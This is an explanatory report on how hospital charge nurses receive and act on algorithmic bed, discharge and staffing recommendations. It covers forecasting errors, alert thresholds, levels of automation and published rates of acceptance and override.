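# How hospital staff respond to algorithmic operational recommendations, and how the charge nurse's role changes

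## What does a charge nurse decide, and what do hospital systems recommend?

A charge nurse is the registered nurse who runs a hospital ward or department during a shift. Charge nurses assign patients to nurses, find beds for new arrivals, request extra staff when the ward is short, and handle problems that come up during the shift. In some hospitals, they also care for their own patients.

Since the late 2010s, hospitals have brought in software that works on the same problems. Some of it forecasts how full the hospital will be, some proposes rosters, and some identifies patients who could leave or nurses who need help. An *operational recommendation* is a proposal about beds, staff, timing or patient movement, as opposed to advice on diagnosis or treatment. An *alert* is a message that some condition has arisen or is forecast, with or without a proposed fix. Hospitals usually present the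 software's output as advice and leave the final decision to a person. How well this works therefore depends a good deal on whether that person acts on good advice, notices bad advice, and can refuse it.

### A shift in Stavanger

For *Actual clinical leadership*, Husebø and Olsen (2019) followed five charge nurses for 40 hours in the emergency department of Stavanger University Hospital in Norway, which triages about 30,000 patients a year. A shift starts with a handover from the outgoing charge nurse. The incoming charge nurse assigns nurses to areas according to their competence, then agrees with the doctor on call how busy the department is, using a written plan with four levels. Fewer than 30 patients in the department indicates level 0 and more than 55 indicates level 3, but the plan also counts patients who have waited over an hour for a doctor or stayed longer than three hours. It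 lists measures to take as the level rises, such as moving patients into the corridor to free treatment beds, shifting nurses to triage, or warning the patient flow coordinator. If there are too few nurses, the charge nurse has written authority to call in more, up to a total of nine.

This is more or less an operational alert on paper, with thresholds and suggested fixes, but staff still used their own judgment. In one exchange, the doctor put the department at level 2. The charge nurse pointed out that the medical wards were nearly full while the surgical wards still had beds, and the estimate became "level 2 to 3". On another shift, a call came in about a house fire downtown. The charge nurse told doctors not to go home, had staff move every patient out to the wards, and asked a nurse to phone for reinforcements.

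Emergency departments are unusually volatile, but charge nurses elsewhere can also work at a fast pace. The best count of their decisions comes from intensive care. In *Managing daily intensive care activities*, Lundgrén-Laine, Kontio and colleagues (2011) asked 12 charge nurses in two Finnish university hospitals to think aloud as they worked, and recorded 62 hours in 2007. They counted only decisions that could not wait, and found 463, about one every eight minutes. Of these, 63% concerned staffing: how many nurses were needed, with what skills, for which patient, now or on the next shift. Another 16% concerned patients' condition and how much care they needed, 6% admissions and 5% discharges. The researchers also followed senior doctors, who made none of the staffing decisions.

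The count doesn't measure whether the decisions were good or which mattered most. Most of the shifts observed were morning shifts. The count also makes the decisions look more separate than they were. When a doctor ordered a special treatment, the charge nurse had to work out where the patient should lie, which nurse could do the work, when to start and who would carry on after the shift changed. Lundgrén-Laine and colleagues call this a bundle. If software proposes one step of a bundle, somebody still has to work out the other steps.

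On ordinary medical and surgical wards, the charge nurse's central task is deciding which nurse cares for which patient. For *Charge Nurse Expertise* (2019), Meyers interviewed 11 people and surveyed 135 about how charge nurses make these assignments. She recommended that any software for the task let the goals, the factors and their weights vary by hospital, unit, charge nurse and even shift. She also found that hospitals had no standard way to judge assignments by patient outcomes, which makes it harder to automate the task or to show that charge nurses do it better than software.

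A charge nurse may not get to decide whether she also takes patients herself. *Assignment-Free Charge Nurses*, from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses (AACN), describes a 44-bed unit where charge nurses ran the shift while caring for patients, and a manager who argued for relieving them of patient care. A charge nurse with her own patients has less time to look at anything on a screen, so this arrangement matters when a hospital adds another source of advice.

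### What she knows and the computer may not

Much of the information charge nurses use could in principle be recorded. In *National survey focusing on the crucial information needs*, a Finnish survey of intensive care shift leaders, at least 70% of respondents rated 57 of 122 pieces of information as absolutely necessary, including the number of patients in the unit and whether a patient needs isolation. But Lundgrén-Laine and colleagues noted that such information was scattered across several systems, and that shift leaders made some decisions from memory and experience alone.

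One of their charge nurses looked at a room and said, "there is one very experienced nurse. It is enough." A headcount would not show that nurse's experience. Staff interviewed for *Barriers, Facilitators, and Strategies for Sustaining the Hospital-Wide "One Bed" Model* (2026), a Chinese study of hospital-wide bed sharing, said that an empty bed was not necessarily suitable. One nurse explained that patients who had had fairly major surgery might need to be nearer the nurses. In *Work Systems Analysis of Emergency Nurse Patient Flow Management* (Benjamin and Giuliano, 2024), an American emergency nurse said that some bedside nurses hold on to patients to avoid having an opening for the next one. A charge nurse who knows which colleagues do this will presumably be somewhat suspicious when the display shows "occupied".

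A computer system could take some of this into account. Hospitals already score how much care each patient needs, and a system could easily store a nurse's years of experience. It is harder to assess how a particular nurse is coping at a given moment, though one of the tools described below attempts to.

### Whom she bargains with

A charge nurse has authority only within her unit and, usually, only during her shift. The nurse manager is responsible for the same unit over months, including its budget and staffing. How close the two roles are depends on the hospital. Bognar's *A multi-perspective qualitative study exploring the charge nurse role and safety practices* found two models in American acute care. Permanent charge nurses acted as an extension of the manager, while rotating ones were clinical nurses who took on the role in addition to their usual work.

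A *bed manager* matches patients to beds across the whole hospital, largely by negotiating. *Effectiveness of clinical criteria in directing patient flow from the emergency department* summarises Allen's ethnography of 40 nurses in a British hospital, which describes the work as "match-making", in which bed managers and nurses rearrange the organisation to create a place where none existed. Emergency department staff want to move patients out, while ward staff want to be sure they can look after those patients when they arrive. In the critical care unit described in *Communication of bed allocation decisions in a critical care unit* (2005), a patient flow specialist who could not talk someone out of an unsafe admission had to call the medical director.

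*Command centre* staff do this kind of coordination from a central room, often for several hospitals. *How Hospital Command Centers Streamline Patient Flow*, from the American Hospital Association (AHA), describes one at AdventHealth in Florida that covers nine campuses and has more than 50 specialists, including nurses, transport technicians, and ambulance and flight dispatchers.

Singhal, Hosking and colleagues (2021), in *A Qualitative Study*, observed eight nurses in charge of the emergency department at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, England, for 21 hours. The nurse in charge and the emergency physician in charge are meant to be equals there. They rarely came into conflict, but when they did, the physician got the result he or she wanted. For example, the physician might want to put patients in the corridor when the nurse lacked the staff for it.

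Job titles vary between hospitals, so a finding about "charge nurses" may concern someone with more or less power than the title suggests. At Addenbrooke's, the "nurse in charge" runs the department, and a "charge nurse" leads only one area of it, such as resuscitation. Finnish researchers write about shift leaders, other hospitals have resource nurses, and HCA Healthcare, an American company with almost 190 hospitals, uses "clinical nurse coordinator". Italian emergency departments may have a "flow manager", whom *Do health care professionals' perceptions help to measure the degree of overcrowding* describes as an experienced nurse who re-examines waiting patients and deals with the bed managers. The site matron at Addenbrooke's looks after bed capacity and patient flow, but in the government hospitals covered by *Factors affecting decision making among nurse managers working in government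 hospitals*, the matron heads the entire nursing department.

### What the software proposes

Operational recommendations now in use fall into five kinds, though some of the examples are closer to information than to advice.

*Capacity forecasts* estimate how full a hospital will be and where patients will be delayed. GE HealthCare's CareIntellect for Operations forecasts 72 hours ahead. Pennic (2026) names Duke Health and Queen's as users in *GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for Operations*.

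*Discharge prompts* identify patients who could leave, or whatever is keeping them in hospital. The AHA reports that Sutter Health, a Californian group, has a display that shows expected discharges alongside bed requests, occupancy and blocked beds for all its hospitals. The display lists information rather than recommending what to do, so somebody still has to decide which discharges to follow up. HCA Healthcare says in *Industry-Leading Innovation Produces Industry-Leading Outcomes* (2026) that it has introduced an early screening process for discharge planning.

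*Bed assignment* means choosing the actual bed. By February 2026, Sutter's command centre was handling patient placement for 11 hospitals, with registered nurses and bed planners working from that same display. A central count of beds does not by itself make the beds usable. *Designing Governance Boundaries for Hospital Bed Management* (2026) argues that a hospital also needs routines, and people with the authority to put one unit's patient in another unit's bed.

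*Nurse-patient assignment* is the charge nurse's core task and the one for which a fully deployed recommendation system is hardest to find. Meyers mentions attempts to automate it, and *Optimising Nurse–Patient Assignments* discusses a proposed machine-learning approach. The closest tool in wide use, HCA's CNC Resource Tool, helps adjust the workload after the shift has begun. This mobile app shows HCA's clinical nurse coordinators which nurses have missed a break, which medications are late and which assessments are missing, so that they can step in. HCA built it with those coordinators and extended it across its medical and surgical units in 2024, according to TechTarget's *How real-time data empowers 'healthy' nursing units at HCA*.

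*Shift scheduling* decides who works when, often weeks ahead. HCA's Timpani uses staff preferences, competencies and scheduling rules to choose a roster from millions of possibilities, according to the company's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025). It started at nine sites in 2023 and is now in nearly 80 hospitals, according to Justice in *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care*.

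Only one of these tools, the CNC Resource Tool, was clearly made for the charge nurse. Others are used by more senior staff. At Cleveland Clinic, for instance, a system built with the data company Palantir shows nurse managers and a central staffing office how many nurses each unit will have over the coming shift, week or month. In such hospitals, the charge nurse may well learn of a recommendation by phone from someone who has already accepted it.

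Researchers have studied few of these systems in ordinary use. Rezapour-Nasrabad and Nasrollahi-Nasrabad (2026), in *Digital Innovations in Nursing Workforce Management*, searched five databases and found 14 primary studies of AI in managing nursing staff. Six were about a system in routine practice, and only two of those measured the system's performance or its effect on operations. Much of the available information about the deployments above comes from the companies that built or bought them.

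### Clinical alerts

The charge nurse also gets *clinical alerts*, which concern a single patient's medical condition. The best-known examples warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Since 2018, HCA has used a sepsis alert called SPOT, which draws on vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' notes.

A sepsis warning usually goes to someone else first and reaches the charge nurse because that person is busy or needs help. Under the staff instructions in Awit, *SPOT ALERT Call Process*, a monitor technician telephones the patient's own nurse, then the charge nurse if the first does not answer, then a manager or the house supervisor. The patient's nurse has 15 minutes from the call to complete a sepsis screening. At the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP), a second-stage alert can recommend a bedside meeting, and the nurse then calls the charge nurse and the clinician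 who writes the orders, according to CHOP's *Inpatient EHR Sepsis Alert and Sepsis Huddle*. Other hospitals send warnings to staff outside the ward. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) reports that the charge nurse of a separate response team receives its warnings that patients are getting worse, which average 8.7 a day at Duke University Hospital.

The second reason both kinds end up with the charge nurse is that a sick patient is also an operational problem. If the sepsis warning is right, the patient may need a dedicated nurse or a bed in intensive care, and someone must cover that nurse's other patients. The bedside nurse and the doctor handle the clinical question, while the charge nurse arranges the staffing and the bed.

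Clinical alerts are nonetheless easier to check than operational recommendations. After a sepsis alert, staff can examine the patient, and later tests will often show whether the alert was right. A proposal to move a nurse from one ward to another helps some patients but may leave others worse off, and no test will show whether it was correct. Findings about clinical alerts may therefore not apply to operational recommendations, even when the same person received both.

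### Accepting, overriding and not answering

*Acceptance* means that a staff member agrees to a recommendation, even if it hasn't been carried out yet. For example, a charge nurse may agree at noon to move a patient but still be waiting for a porter at three. An *override* is a deliberate decision to reject or change the recommendation. *Non-response* covers everything else, including alerts that nobody saw and alerts that someone read but did nothing about. Computer records can obscure the difference between an override and a non-response, because a bed that stays occupied looks the same after either. A recorded click is also weak evidence of how staff responded. For example, the SPOT instructions require the technician to press "Acknowledge" within five minutes, before any nurse has assessed the patient.

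Either answer can be mistaken. Following a bad recommendation is a *wrong acceptance*, and refusing a good one is a *wrong rejection*.

*Human oversight* here means that a particular person can see what the system proposes, has the time and information to judge it, and has the power to change it. That power, called *override authority*, has to exist in practice as well as on paper. HCA's own account of Timpani quotes Chesaney Leach, a director of medical and surgical services, who promised worried staff that she would check the schedules herself. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a critical report for the AI Now Institute, opens with Susan, a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, who turns up for a shift she had asked not to work. She had spent the week looking for someone on staff who could override the scheduling system, but found nobody.

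## How does a system turn hospital data into an alert or a proposed fix?

Software that warns of a bed shortage usually collects data from the hospital's records, forecasts how many patients will arrive and leave, and then either compares the forecast with a limit or searches for the best plan. It then sends a message to someone who is supposed to act by a certain time. If that person does nothing, the message may go to someone else. Errors in one step carry into the next, so a charge nurse who reads "expedite discharges" may not be able to tell whether the cause is a real shortage or a bed whose status somebody forgot to update.

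### The records

*Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* (King, Farrington and colleagues, 2022) describes how a system at a London teaching hospital turns patient records into forecasts of admissions from the emergency department. New entries in the electronic record reach the system's database within five minutes. The software uses each patient's age, manner of arrival, location in the department, test results and requests for a specialist. The number of measurements taken also helps predict admission, presumably because staff check sicker patients more often.

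A computer system with only a five-minute delay still can't use observations that staff haven't entered. If a nurse takes a patient's observations at 10:00 and enters them at 11:30, the 11:00 forecast won't include them. In *Toward Real-Time Discharge Volume Predictions in Multisite Health Care Systems*, Acosta-Perez, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) tested discharge forecasts on about 175,000 past discharges from two hospitals in the American Midwest, and warned that some of the data they used would not be available live. Some databases update only once a day, and hospitals differ in how and when staff record the same event. A model can therefore do well on old records, which include the late entries, but worse on a working ward.

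Some late entries harm the forecast more than others. *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning* found that data on medication and hospital capacity were the most useful for predicting discharge, while physiotherapy contacts mattered relatively little. A switch to oral medication usually means that the patient is improving. If staff don't record the switch until the evening, any forecast made before then lacks one of its most useful inputs.

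Bed status data can also be wrong. The display may list a bed as clean before the cleaner has finished, or as occupied after the patient has gone. *The CARE Framework* (Varghese, 2026), a review of hospital command centres, warns that data on bed status, staffing and discharge readiness can be late, incomplete or shaped by local pressures. Bedside nurses create one such pressure when they hold on to patients to avoid a new arrival. Location sensors can catch some of these errors, since a patient's badge shows when the patient has left the room, but they don't show whether the bed is ready for the next patient.

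### The forecast

The London software gives each patient in the emergency department a probability of admission, using one of 12 models depending on how long the patient has been there. It combines these probabilities into a distribution for the total number of admissions, works out how many are likely in the next four or eight hours, and adds an estimate for people who haven't arrived yet. In tests on pre-pandemic data, its eight-hour forecast at 16:00 was off by 4 admissions on average, compared with 6.5 for the hospital's usual method, a six-week rolling average.

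After COVID-19 arrived, the gap narrowed to 4.2 versus 4.9. The hospital also opened a same-day emergency care service to avoid unnecessary admissions, which changed how the department worked. King and colleagues retrained their models on data from after the change, and one part of the software now updates every night. Without this maintenance, a forecast can become less accurate even when the software shows no fault.

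Forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they are made. Acosta-Perez and colleagues forecast discharges between noon and 16:00. At a 505-bed hospital, the average error was 11% for forecasts made at noon and 16% for those made at 08:00. At a 56-bed hospital, the errors were 24% and 35%. They suggest the smaller hospital's errors were larger because it had less data and its discharges were less standardised. Small numbers are also harder to predict in percentage terms, so discharges from a single ward are likely to be even harder to forecast.

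Other systems make forecasts for each inpatient. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) describes one at seven hospitals in Connecticut. Every morning, it estimates each patient's chance of leaving within 24 and 48 hours. For one patient, the estimated risk of death or transfer to a hospice jumped from 2% to 24%, which triggered a red alert. Later in the stay, the patient's chance of leaving within 48 hours rose from 31% to 58% overnight, which triggered a green alert, and the patient went home the next day.

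Adding up such probabilities to get a total for the ward can produce a biased figure that fails to pick up changing conditions, as *Calibrate to Operate* found using data from an emergency department. Small errors in the same direction add up. If the software overstates the chance of discharge by 0.05 for each of 20 patients, the ward will expect one more free bed than it should.

### Twenty patients, eleven arrivals

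An invented ward shows what happens between the forecast and the alert. It has 24 beds and 20 patients. Six patients have a 0.8 chance of leaving today, six have a 0.5 chance and eight have a 0.1 chance. The expected number of discharges is

6 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.1 = 8.6.

For a patient with probability *p* of leaving, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). If the discharges are independent, the variances add up to

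6 × 0.16 + 6 × 0.25 + 8 × 0.09 = 3.18,

so the standard deviation is about 1.8. Even if every probability is exactly right, the count will typically be off by one or two patients.

Eleven new patients are due and four beds are empty, so at least seven patients must leave. On average the ward ends up with 1.6 beds to spare. But there is roughly a 12% chance that fewer than seven leave and somebody has no bed.

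A screen that shows "8.6 expected discharges" doesn't show that risk, and an alert that reads "bed shortage predicted" doesn't show that the risk is only 12%. The alert also leaves out that, in about two thirds of the cases where the ward does run short, it is short by a single bed, and it doesn't indicate which patients' discharges to work on. If the charge nurse can make sure that one of the patients with a 0.5 probability of leaving does leave, the chance of a shortage falls from 12% to 6%. Working on a patient with a 0.8 probability achieves less, since that patient will probably leave anyway.

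The 12% also depends on assumptions that an alert is unlikely to include. Discharges are rarely independent, because one pharmacist may be preparing everybody's medicines and one late ward round can hold up six people. If every pair of discharges has a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 3 and the chance of a shortage roughly doubles, to 24%. The 11 arrivals may also be an estimate. Random arrivals are usually modelled with a Poisson distribution, which the London team used for patients still to come. If 11 is the average of such a distribution, the chance of a shortage is about 28% even with independent discharges.

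Finally, the calculation covers a whole day. Seven patients may leave by evening while the new ones arrive at noon.

### When is an alert worth sending?

Whether 12% deserves an alert depends on what it costs to act. Let *p* be the chance that the ward will run short. If it does, having acted brings a benefit *B*, after subtracting the effort. If it doesn't, the action wastes *C*. On average, acting gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worthwhile when

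*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

Suppose that needless action wastes 15 minutes and needed action saves 60. The alert threshold is then 15/(15 + 60), or 20%. At a 12% risk, acting would save about 7 minutes on average and waste about 13, so the system should not send an alert. At the 24% or 28% above, it should. Whether the charge nurse gets an alert can therefore depend on whether the system assumes that patients leave independently.

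The rule treats all minutes as equal, but they belong to different people. The 15 minutes might be the charge nurse's time on the phone, while the 60 are a patient's wait in the emergency department. If the hospital values a minute of her time at two minutes of waiting, *C* becomes 30 and the threshold rises to a third. If *C* stays at 15 but the waiting patient holds up two others for an hour each, *B* becomes 180 and the threshold drops below 8%, so even the original 12% justifies an alert. An alert that is worthwhile for the hospital may still not benefit the charge nurse, who makes the calls so that another department gets a bed sooner. The rule also doesn't account for how each alert affects her response to later ones.

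*Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions* (Cheng, Argon and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar trade-off explicit for a whole emergency department. Normally, staff request a ward bed only after a doctor has decided to admit the patient. In the proposed system, software would request some beds earlier, based on how many current patients are likely to need one. The model applies one penalty when admitted patients wait for a bed and another when prepared beds stand idle. It can add a third for sharp swings in the number of requests, because these can slow down the rest of the hospital. Managers choose how much weight each penalty carries.

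One of the methods Cheng and colleagues tested treats the decision as a *newsvendor problem*, named after a seller who must buy papers before knowing how many people will want one. In the textbook version, the seller keeps adding papers as long as the chance of selling one more exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*), which is the threshold rule applied to each paper in turn. In simulations based on a large emergency department, the policies the team tested cut the average wait for a ward bed by 30% to 70%, with modest idle time for the beds. None of the three penalties includes the charge nurse's time.

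Some products use a score instead of a probability. GE HealthCare's *Leveraging AI to predict hospital chaos before it happens* describes software, then still in development, that scores sources of pressure such as staffing, imaging delays and waits for a ward bed from 1 to 100. Some measures trigger an alert when they pass a configured limit, and hospitals choose how much weight each score gets in the total. A score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of a shortage, so a hospital can't use it in the rule above without first checking how often a score of 80 led to one.

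### From a forecast to a proposed fix

A threshold can determine when a system sends a warning, but not what remedy to use. Acosta-Perez and colleagues call their predictions informative but "not prescriptive", and say that the predictions' value depends on the skill of whoever uses them. In their example, a hospital holds back beds for patients coming out of surgery or intensive care. If the forecast shows many afternoon discharges, some of those beds could go to emergency patients in the morning, but someone still has to decide how many.

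An *optimiser* is software that makes this kind of choice by comparing possible plans against a goal and a set of limits. In *Hospital-wide Inpatient Flow Optimization*, Bertsimas and Pauphilet propose one that assigns beds across an entire hospital. It takes requests from the emergency department, scheduled surgery and outside transfers, and allows for expected discharges. They evaluated it in simulations based on a large academic medical centre. HCA's scheduling tool, Timpani, compares possible shift schedules in a similar way.

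The plan that the software ranks best may be impossible on the ward, because the optimiser accounts only for what its designers included. For example, the bed-request model of Cheng and colleagues assumes that beds are largely interchangeable, which fits general medicine best. In the North Carolina hospital group they worked with, general medicine's share of patients admitted from the emergency department ranged from 16% at an academic hospital to 70% at a large non-academic one. However, the benefits persisted when they reran the simulation with only a fraction of beds open to early requests.

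Staff are even less interchangeable. Varghese notes that a nurse trained for one intensive care unit may not be ready to work safely in another without orientation or supervision. An optimiser that counts only "intensive care nurses" would treat nurses from the two units as interchangeable, unless somebody has recorded each nurse's competencies and kept the list up to date.

### The message, the recipient and the deadline

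The London forecasts reach the hospital's bed planners by email at 06:00, 12:00, 16:00 and 22:00, when they write their own capacity reports. The planners asked for this schedule. The software calculates how likely each total is, so the planners get more than a single number. Acosta-Perez and colleagues built models that produced single numbers, but they recommend giving a range, partly because staff are unlikely to trust a number that is often somewhat off.

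In the Connecticut software, staff can also click on a prediction to see which facts about the patient raised or lowered it, such as age or a recent test result. This helps them judge the prediction, but it may not help them much with the fix, because the charge nurse can't tell from a high chance of discharge tomorrow what is keeping the patient in bed today.

The message also has to reach someone who can act on it. On the invented ward, one patient at 0.5 might be waiting for a doctor's signature, another for medicines and a third for a daughter to drive them home. The charge nurse can follow up on all three, but she can't sign the order or fill the prescription. If the alert goes only to her, she has to pass it on. Na and colleagues avoided some of this relaying by giving their predictions to doctors, nurses and case managers for the daily review of patients, where staff with different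 powers already discuss the same list. GE's CareIntellect for Operations sends recommendations to charge nurses and unit managers, according to Pennic.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that hospitals may accept requests for a number of beds more readily than requests for a named patient's bed, since staff don't end up preparing a bed for a particular patient who then goes home. But a request for "three more beds by two o'clock" leaves the ward to work out which three beds to provide.

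An alert is useful only if it leaves enough time for the fix to work. If it takes three hours to arrange a discharge and the new patients arrive at 16:00, the charge nurse needs the alert by 13:00. A forecast made that early is less accurate than a later one. Acosta-Perez and colleagues warn that errors in a four-hour forecast could leave surgical patients without a bed after their operations.

Hourly updates can reflect problems that arise during the day, which a forecast made once each morning can't. *Early Warning Software for Emergency Department Crowding* (2023) describes a system that made live forecasts every hour for five months in a Nordic emergency department, and Pennic writes that CareIntellect recalculates its discharge estimates hourly. However, an hourly update may also change a proposal after the charge nurse has begun to act on it.

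*Escalation* means passing a problem upwards when nobody responds. Varghese sees it as part of what separates an AI command centre from an ordinary dashboard, because the centre has a set path for escalation and a particular person has to follow up. According to the review, only 68 of 6,093 American hospitals have such a centre in full operation. Elsewhere the path may be a list of phone numbers, like the one for HCA's sepsis alert.

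Escalation can fail in two ways. If clicking "Acknowledge" stops the escalation timer, the message goes no further, even if the bed is still occupied. A message that does escalate reaches someone with more authority who usually knows less about the ward. For example, a house supervisor can order a transfer but may not know that the empty bed is next to a patient who has been shouting all night.

### How much does the system do by itself?

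In all of these examples, a person decides whether to act, which is a design choice. The usual way to describe the alternatives is a ten-level scale that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The table applies it to the invented ward, where speeding up a discharge means sending tasks to the pharmacy and the porters.

| Level | What the computer does | On the ward |
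|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help with the decision | The charge nurse goes through the patients herself |
| 2 | Lists all the options | She sees every way to free a bed |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | She sees three possible discharges |
| 4 | Proposes one | She sees one discharge to speed up |
| 5 | Acts if a person approves | The tasks go out when she clicks "yes" |
| 6 | Acts unless a person objects in time | The tasks go out at noon unless she clicks "no" |
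| 7 | Acts, then informs a person | The tasks go out and she gets a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person who asks | She can look the tasks up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only when its own rules call for it | She hears only if the pharmacy is late |
| 10 | Acts without involving anyone | She never hears about it |

A single product can automate different functions to different levels. In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The London system gathers and analyses data without human help, but the bed planners choose and carry out every action.

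CareIntellect for Operations, which GE launched on September 15, 2026, also proposes what to do. Pennic describes its recommendations as prioritised guidance, which would put it at level 3 or 4 for choosing an action. GE HealthCare's product page, *CareIntellect for Operations*, likewise presents the software as a source of insights that teams then act on. Duke and Queen's were to be the first to install it, so this placement is based on product descriptions rather than on how a ward uses it.

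Some software already makes small changes by itself. According to *Create inpatient capacity and reduce excess days with AI teammates* (2024), a brochure from the American software company Qventus, the company's "AI teammates" fill in each patient's estimated discharge date and destination by the first morning after admission. If nobody has to confirm the entry, that is at least level 7, though the software only changes an entry in the record. But a case manager may book transport for that date, and a bed planner may count on the bed being free. A charge nurse who thinks the patient needs two more days then has to notice the entry and correct it, instead of rejecting a proposal.

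Vendors also advertise patient-flow agents, programs that carry out several steps towards a goal. These agents send reminders to therapists, assign discharge tasks and reorder the queue for scans. A system that sends a reminder without anyone's approval has acted, even if the therapist is free to ignore the reminder. The reminder takes some of the therapist's time, which a hospital can easily leave out of *C* when it sets the threshold.

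In *From alarm fatigue to intelligent intervention*, Partovi (2026), an executive at Philips, imagines a system higher on the scale, at roughly level 9. The example is a clinical alarm, not an operational recommendation. An agent works out that a patient's oxygen sensor has slipped off, checks that she is awake, asks her to put it back and records what happened. It tells the nurse only if the reading fails to recover or the risk looks higher. Partovi adds that staff must be able to see what such agents did and override them.

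There is little research on how nurse managers use these systems. Rezapour-Nasrabad and Nasrollahi-Nasrabad found six primary studies of AI that supports nurse managers' decisions, and only two covered systems in routine use.

For a busy charge nurse, the biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6, because at level 6 a proposal she doesn't answer goes ahead instead of lapsing. Suppose she misses one message in four, which is plausible if she makes an urgent decision every eight minutes, as the Finnish charge nurses did. At level 5, a quarter of the good proposals are not carried out. At level 6, the good proposals she misses go ahead, but so do a quarter of the bad ones, unchecked. A proposal she approved and one she never saw may look the same in the record.

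Level 6 is therefore easier to justify for actions that staff can undo. If the software sends the pharmacy a request to prepare discharge medicines for a patient who then stays, the pharmacist loses some time. If it assigns the last bed near the nurses' station, the charge nurse may have to move a patient to free it.

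## How often do staff act on operational recommendations?

There is no reliable general figure, because few hospitals have published how often their staff follow algorithmic recommendations. The best single figure comes from *Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which reports that nursing leaders in one large American emergency department followed the software's staffing recommendation on 17% of day shifts. Most other accounts describe results, such as shorter stays or more satisfied staff, but not how often staff followed the advice. The published rates are hard to compare because researchers count different things.

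### From 100 recommendations to 30 actions

A recommendation changes something on the ward only if the system delivers it, someone sees it, that person accepts it, and staff carry it out in time. If the rates for these steps were 90%, 70%, 60% and 80%, each as a share of the recommendations that passed the previous step, staff would carry out about 30% of all recommendations in time.

| Step | Rate | Left out of 100 | What the computer record may show |
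|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the right person | 90% | 90 | The message went out |
| Seen | 70% | 63 | Someone opened a screen that also listed other items |
| Accepted | 60% | 38 | A click, or nothing if the person agreed aloud |
| Carried out in time | 80% | 30 | The bed or roster changed, for whatever reason |

This hospital could truthfully report an acceptance rate of 60%, although staff carry out only 30 of every 100 recommendations. It could also make the mistake of spending its money on raising acceptance. Even if staff accepted every recommendation they saw, they would carry out only 50 in 100, because they never notice many of them.

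Staff may agree to a recommendation without carrying it out. *Evaluating the implementation and effectiveness of antimicrobial stewardship interventions* followed 109 recommendations about antibiotics for surgical patients. Prescribers verbally agreed to 78 (72%), but staff carried out only 39 (36%). In 21 cases the patient went home before anyone wrote the order, and in 18 the prescriber was unavailable because of a handoff or a weekend. The advice was clinical and came from people, so the rates may not apply to software that proposes bed moves. But a free bed can also be taken while someone looks for the person who has to approve the move.

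When a system sends repeated messages about the same event, the rate at which staff act on them depends on whether messages or events are counted. *An alert tool to promote lung protective ventilation* describes a clinical system that sent 2,876 messages about 455 events in which a patient might have had a severe lung injury, or about six messages per event. Clinicians followed 48% of the recommendations in those messages within a set time. If a charge nurse got six messages about one bed and acted after the last, her rate would be 17% by message and 100% by event.

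### What the records leave out

Hospital computer systems usually record what staff did, but rarely why they did nothing. *Event-based knowledge elicitation of operating room management decision-making* gives an example from surgery. The audit trail shows when staff move an operation to another room at 15:00. But if they could have moved it and didn't, the system stores no reason, so an override looks the same as a non-response.

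Even researchers who set out to classify each response can't always tell whether staff accepted a recommendation. *Short communication and clear content of geriatric recommendations matter!* covers advice on hospital patients aged 85 or over with heart conditions. Staff accepted 56% of the recommendations and partly accepted another 11%. Doctors explicitly declined 1% and patients 3%, while the outcome of 19% was unclear. Counting every recommendation that wasn't at least partly accepted as an override would give an override rate of 33%, about eight times the 4% that doctors or patients explicitly declined.

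The opposite error is to credit the software with outcomes that would have happened anyway. On the invented ward with 24 beds, six patients had a 0.8 chance of leaving that day. If the software prompts the charge nurse to discharge those six, about five will leave even if she never opens the message, and she will appear in the log to have followed roughly 80% of the prompts. Suppose the software instead lists the eight patients with a 0.1 chance, and her phone calls help get three of them home. The logged rate is then only 38%, but she has freed about two extra beds, compared with none in the first case. A high rate may therefore mean that the advice was redundant.

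Timestamps help somewhat in judging whether a prompt caused an action. If the pharmacy got the discharge prescription at 09:00 and the prompt arrived at 09:30, the prompt can't have caused the prescription. But if a doctor decided at 09:00 and typed nothing until 10:00, the prompt would wrongly appear to have worked.

### Nurse staffing

The emergency department that Hu and colleagues studied treats about 90,000 patients a year. It set its base roster six weeks ahead, and leaders could offer incentive pay to bring in extra nurses at short notice. Each day before noon, the new system emailed the nursing leaders a forecast for the next day, a recommended number of nurses, and links for reporting whether they had followed the recommendation. After a three-week trial, the emails stopped for 57 days while the department used its old method. The new system then ran for 69 days in the summer of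 2022.

The leaders reported on every shift. The 17% for day shifts corresponds to 12 of 69. On another 28 day shifts (41%), they said they could not find enough nurses. The third most common answer overall was that they had called in more nurses than the software recommended because they expected more patients. Those were clearly overrides, but on the 28 day shifts the leaders may well have agreed with the software and tried to find the nurses.

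The 17% also doesn't show how close the department came to the recommended staffing. On average, it was 3.5 nurses short at any given time. The averages that Hu and colleagues give imply that about 18.6 nurses were working when the software recommended about 22, so the department had roughly 84% of the recommended nurses even though it followed the recommendation exactly on only a small share of shifts. However, the software never recommended fewer nurses than the roster already had, and on some days it may have recommended no extra nurses, in which case leaders could have followed the recommendation by doing nothing.

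The study's main result is a saving of $162 an hour in staffing costs without a significant change in most measures of patient flow, but much of that saving seems to come from the department's failure to find all the nurses the system recommended. About 21 nurses worked at a time before the new system, and the department would have used slightly more if its leaders had managed to follow every recommendation. Hu and colleagues credit the saving to better matching of staff to demand, and the mismatch did fall by about a third. But the average wait to see a clinician rose from about 29 to 33 minutes, and the number of nurses employed fell from 60 to 53 between the two periods. In a separate analysis, each missing nurse was associated with about two more minutes of waiting per patient.

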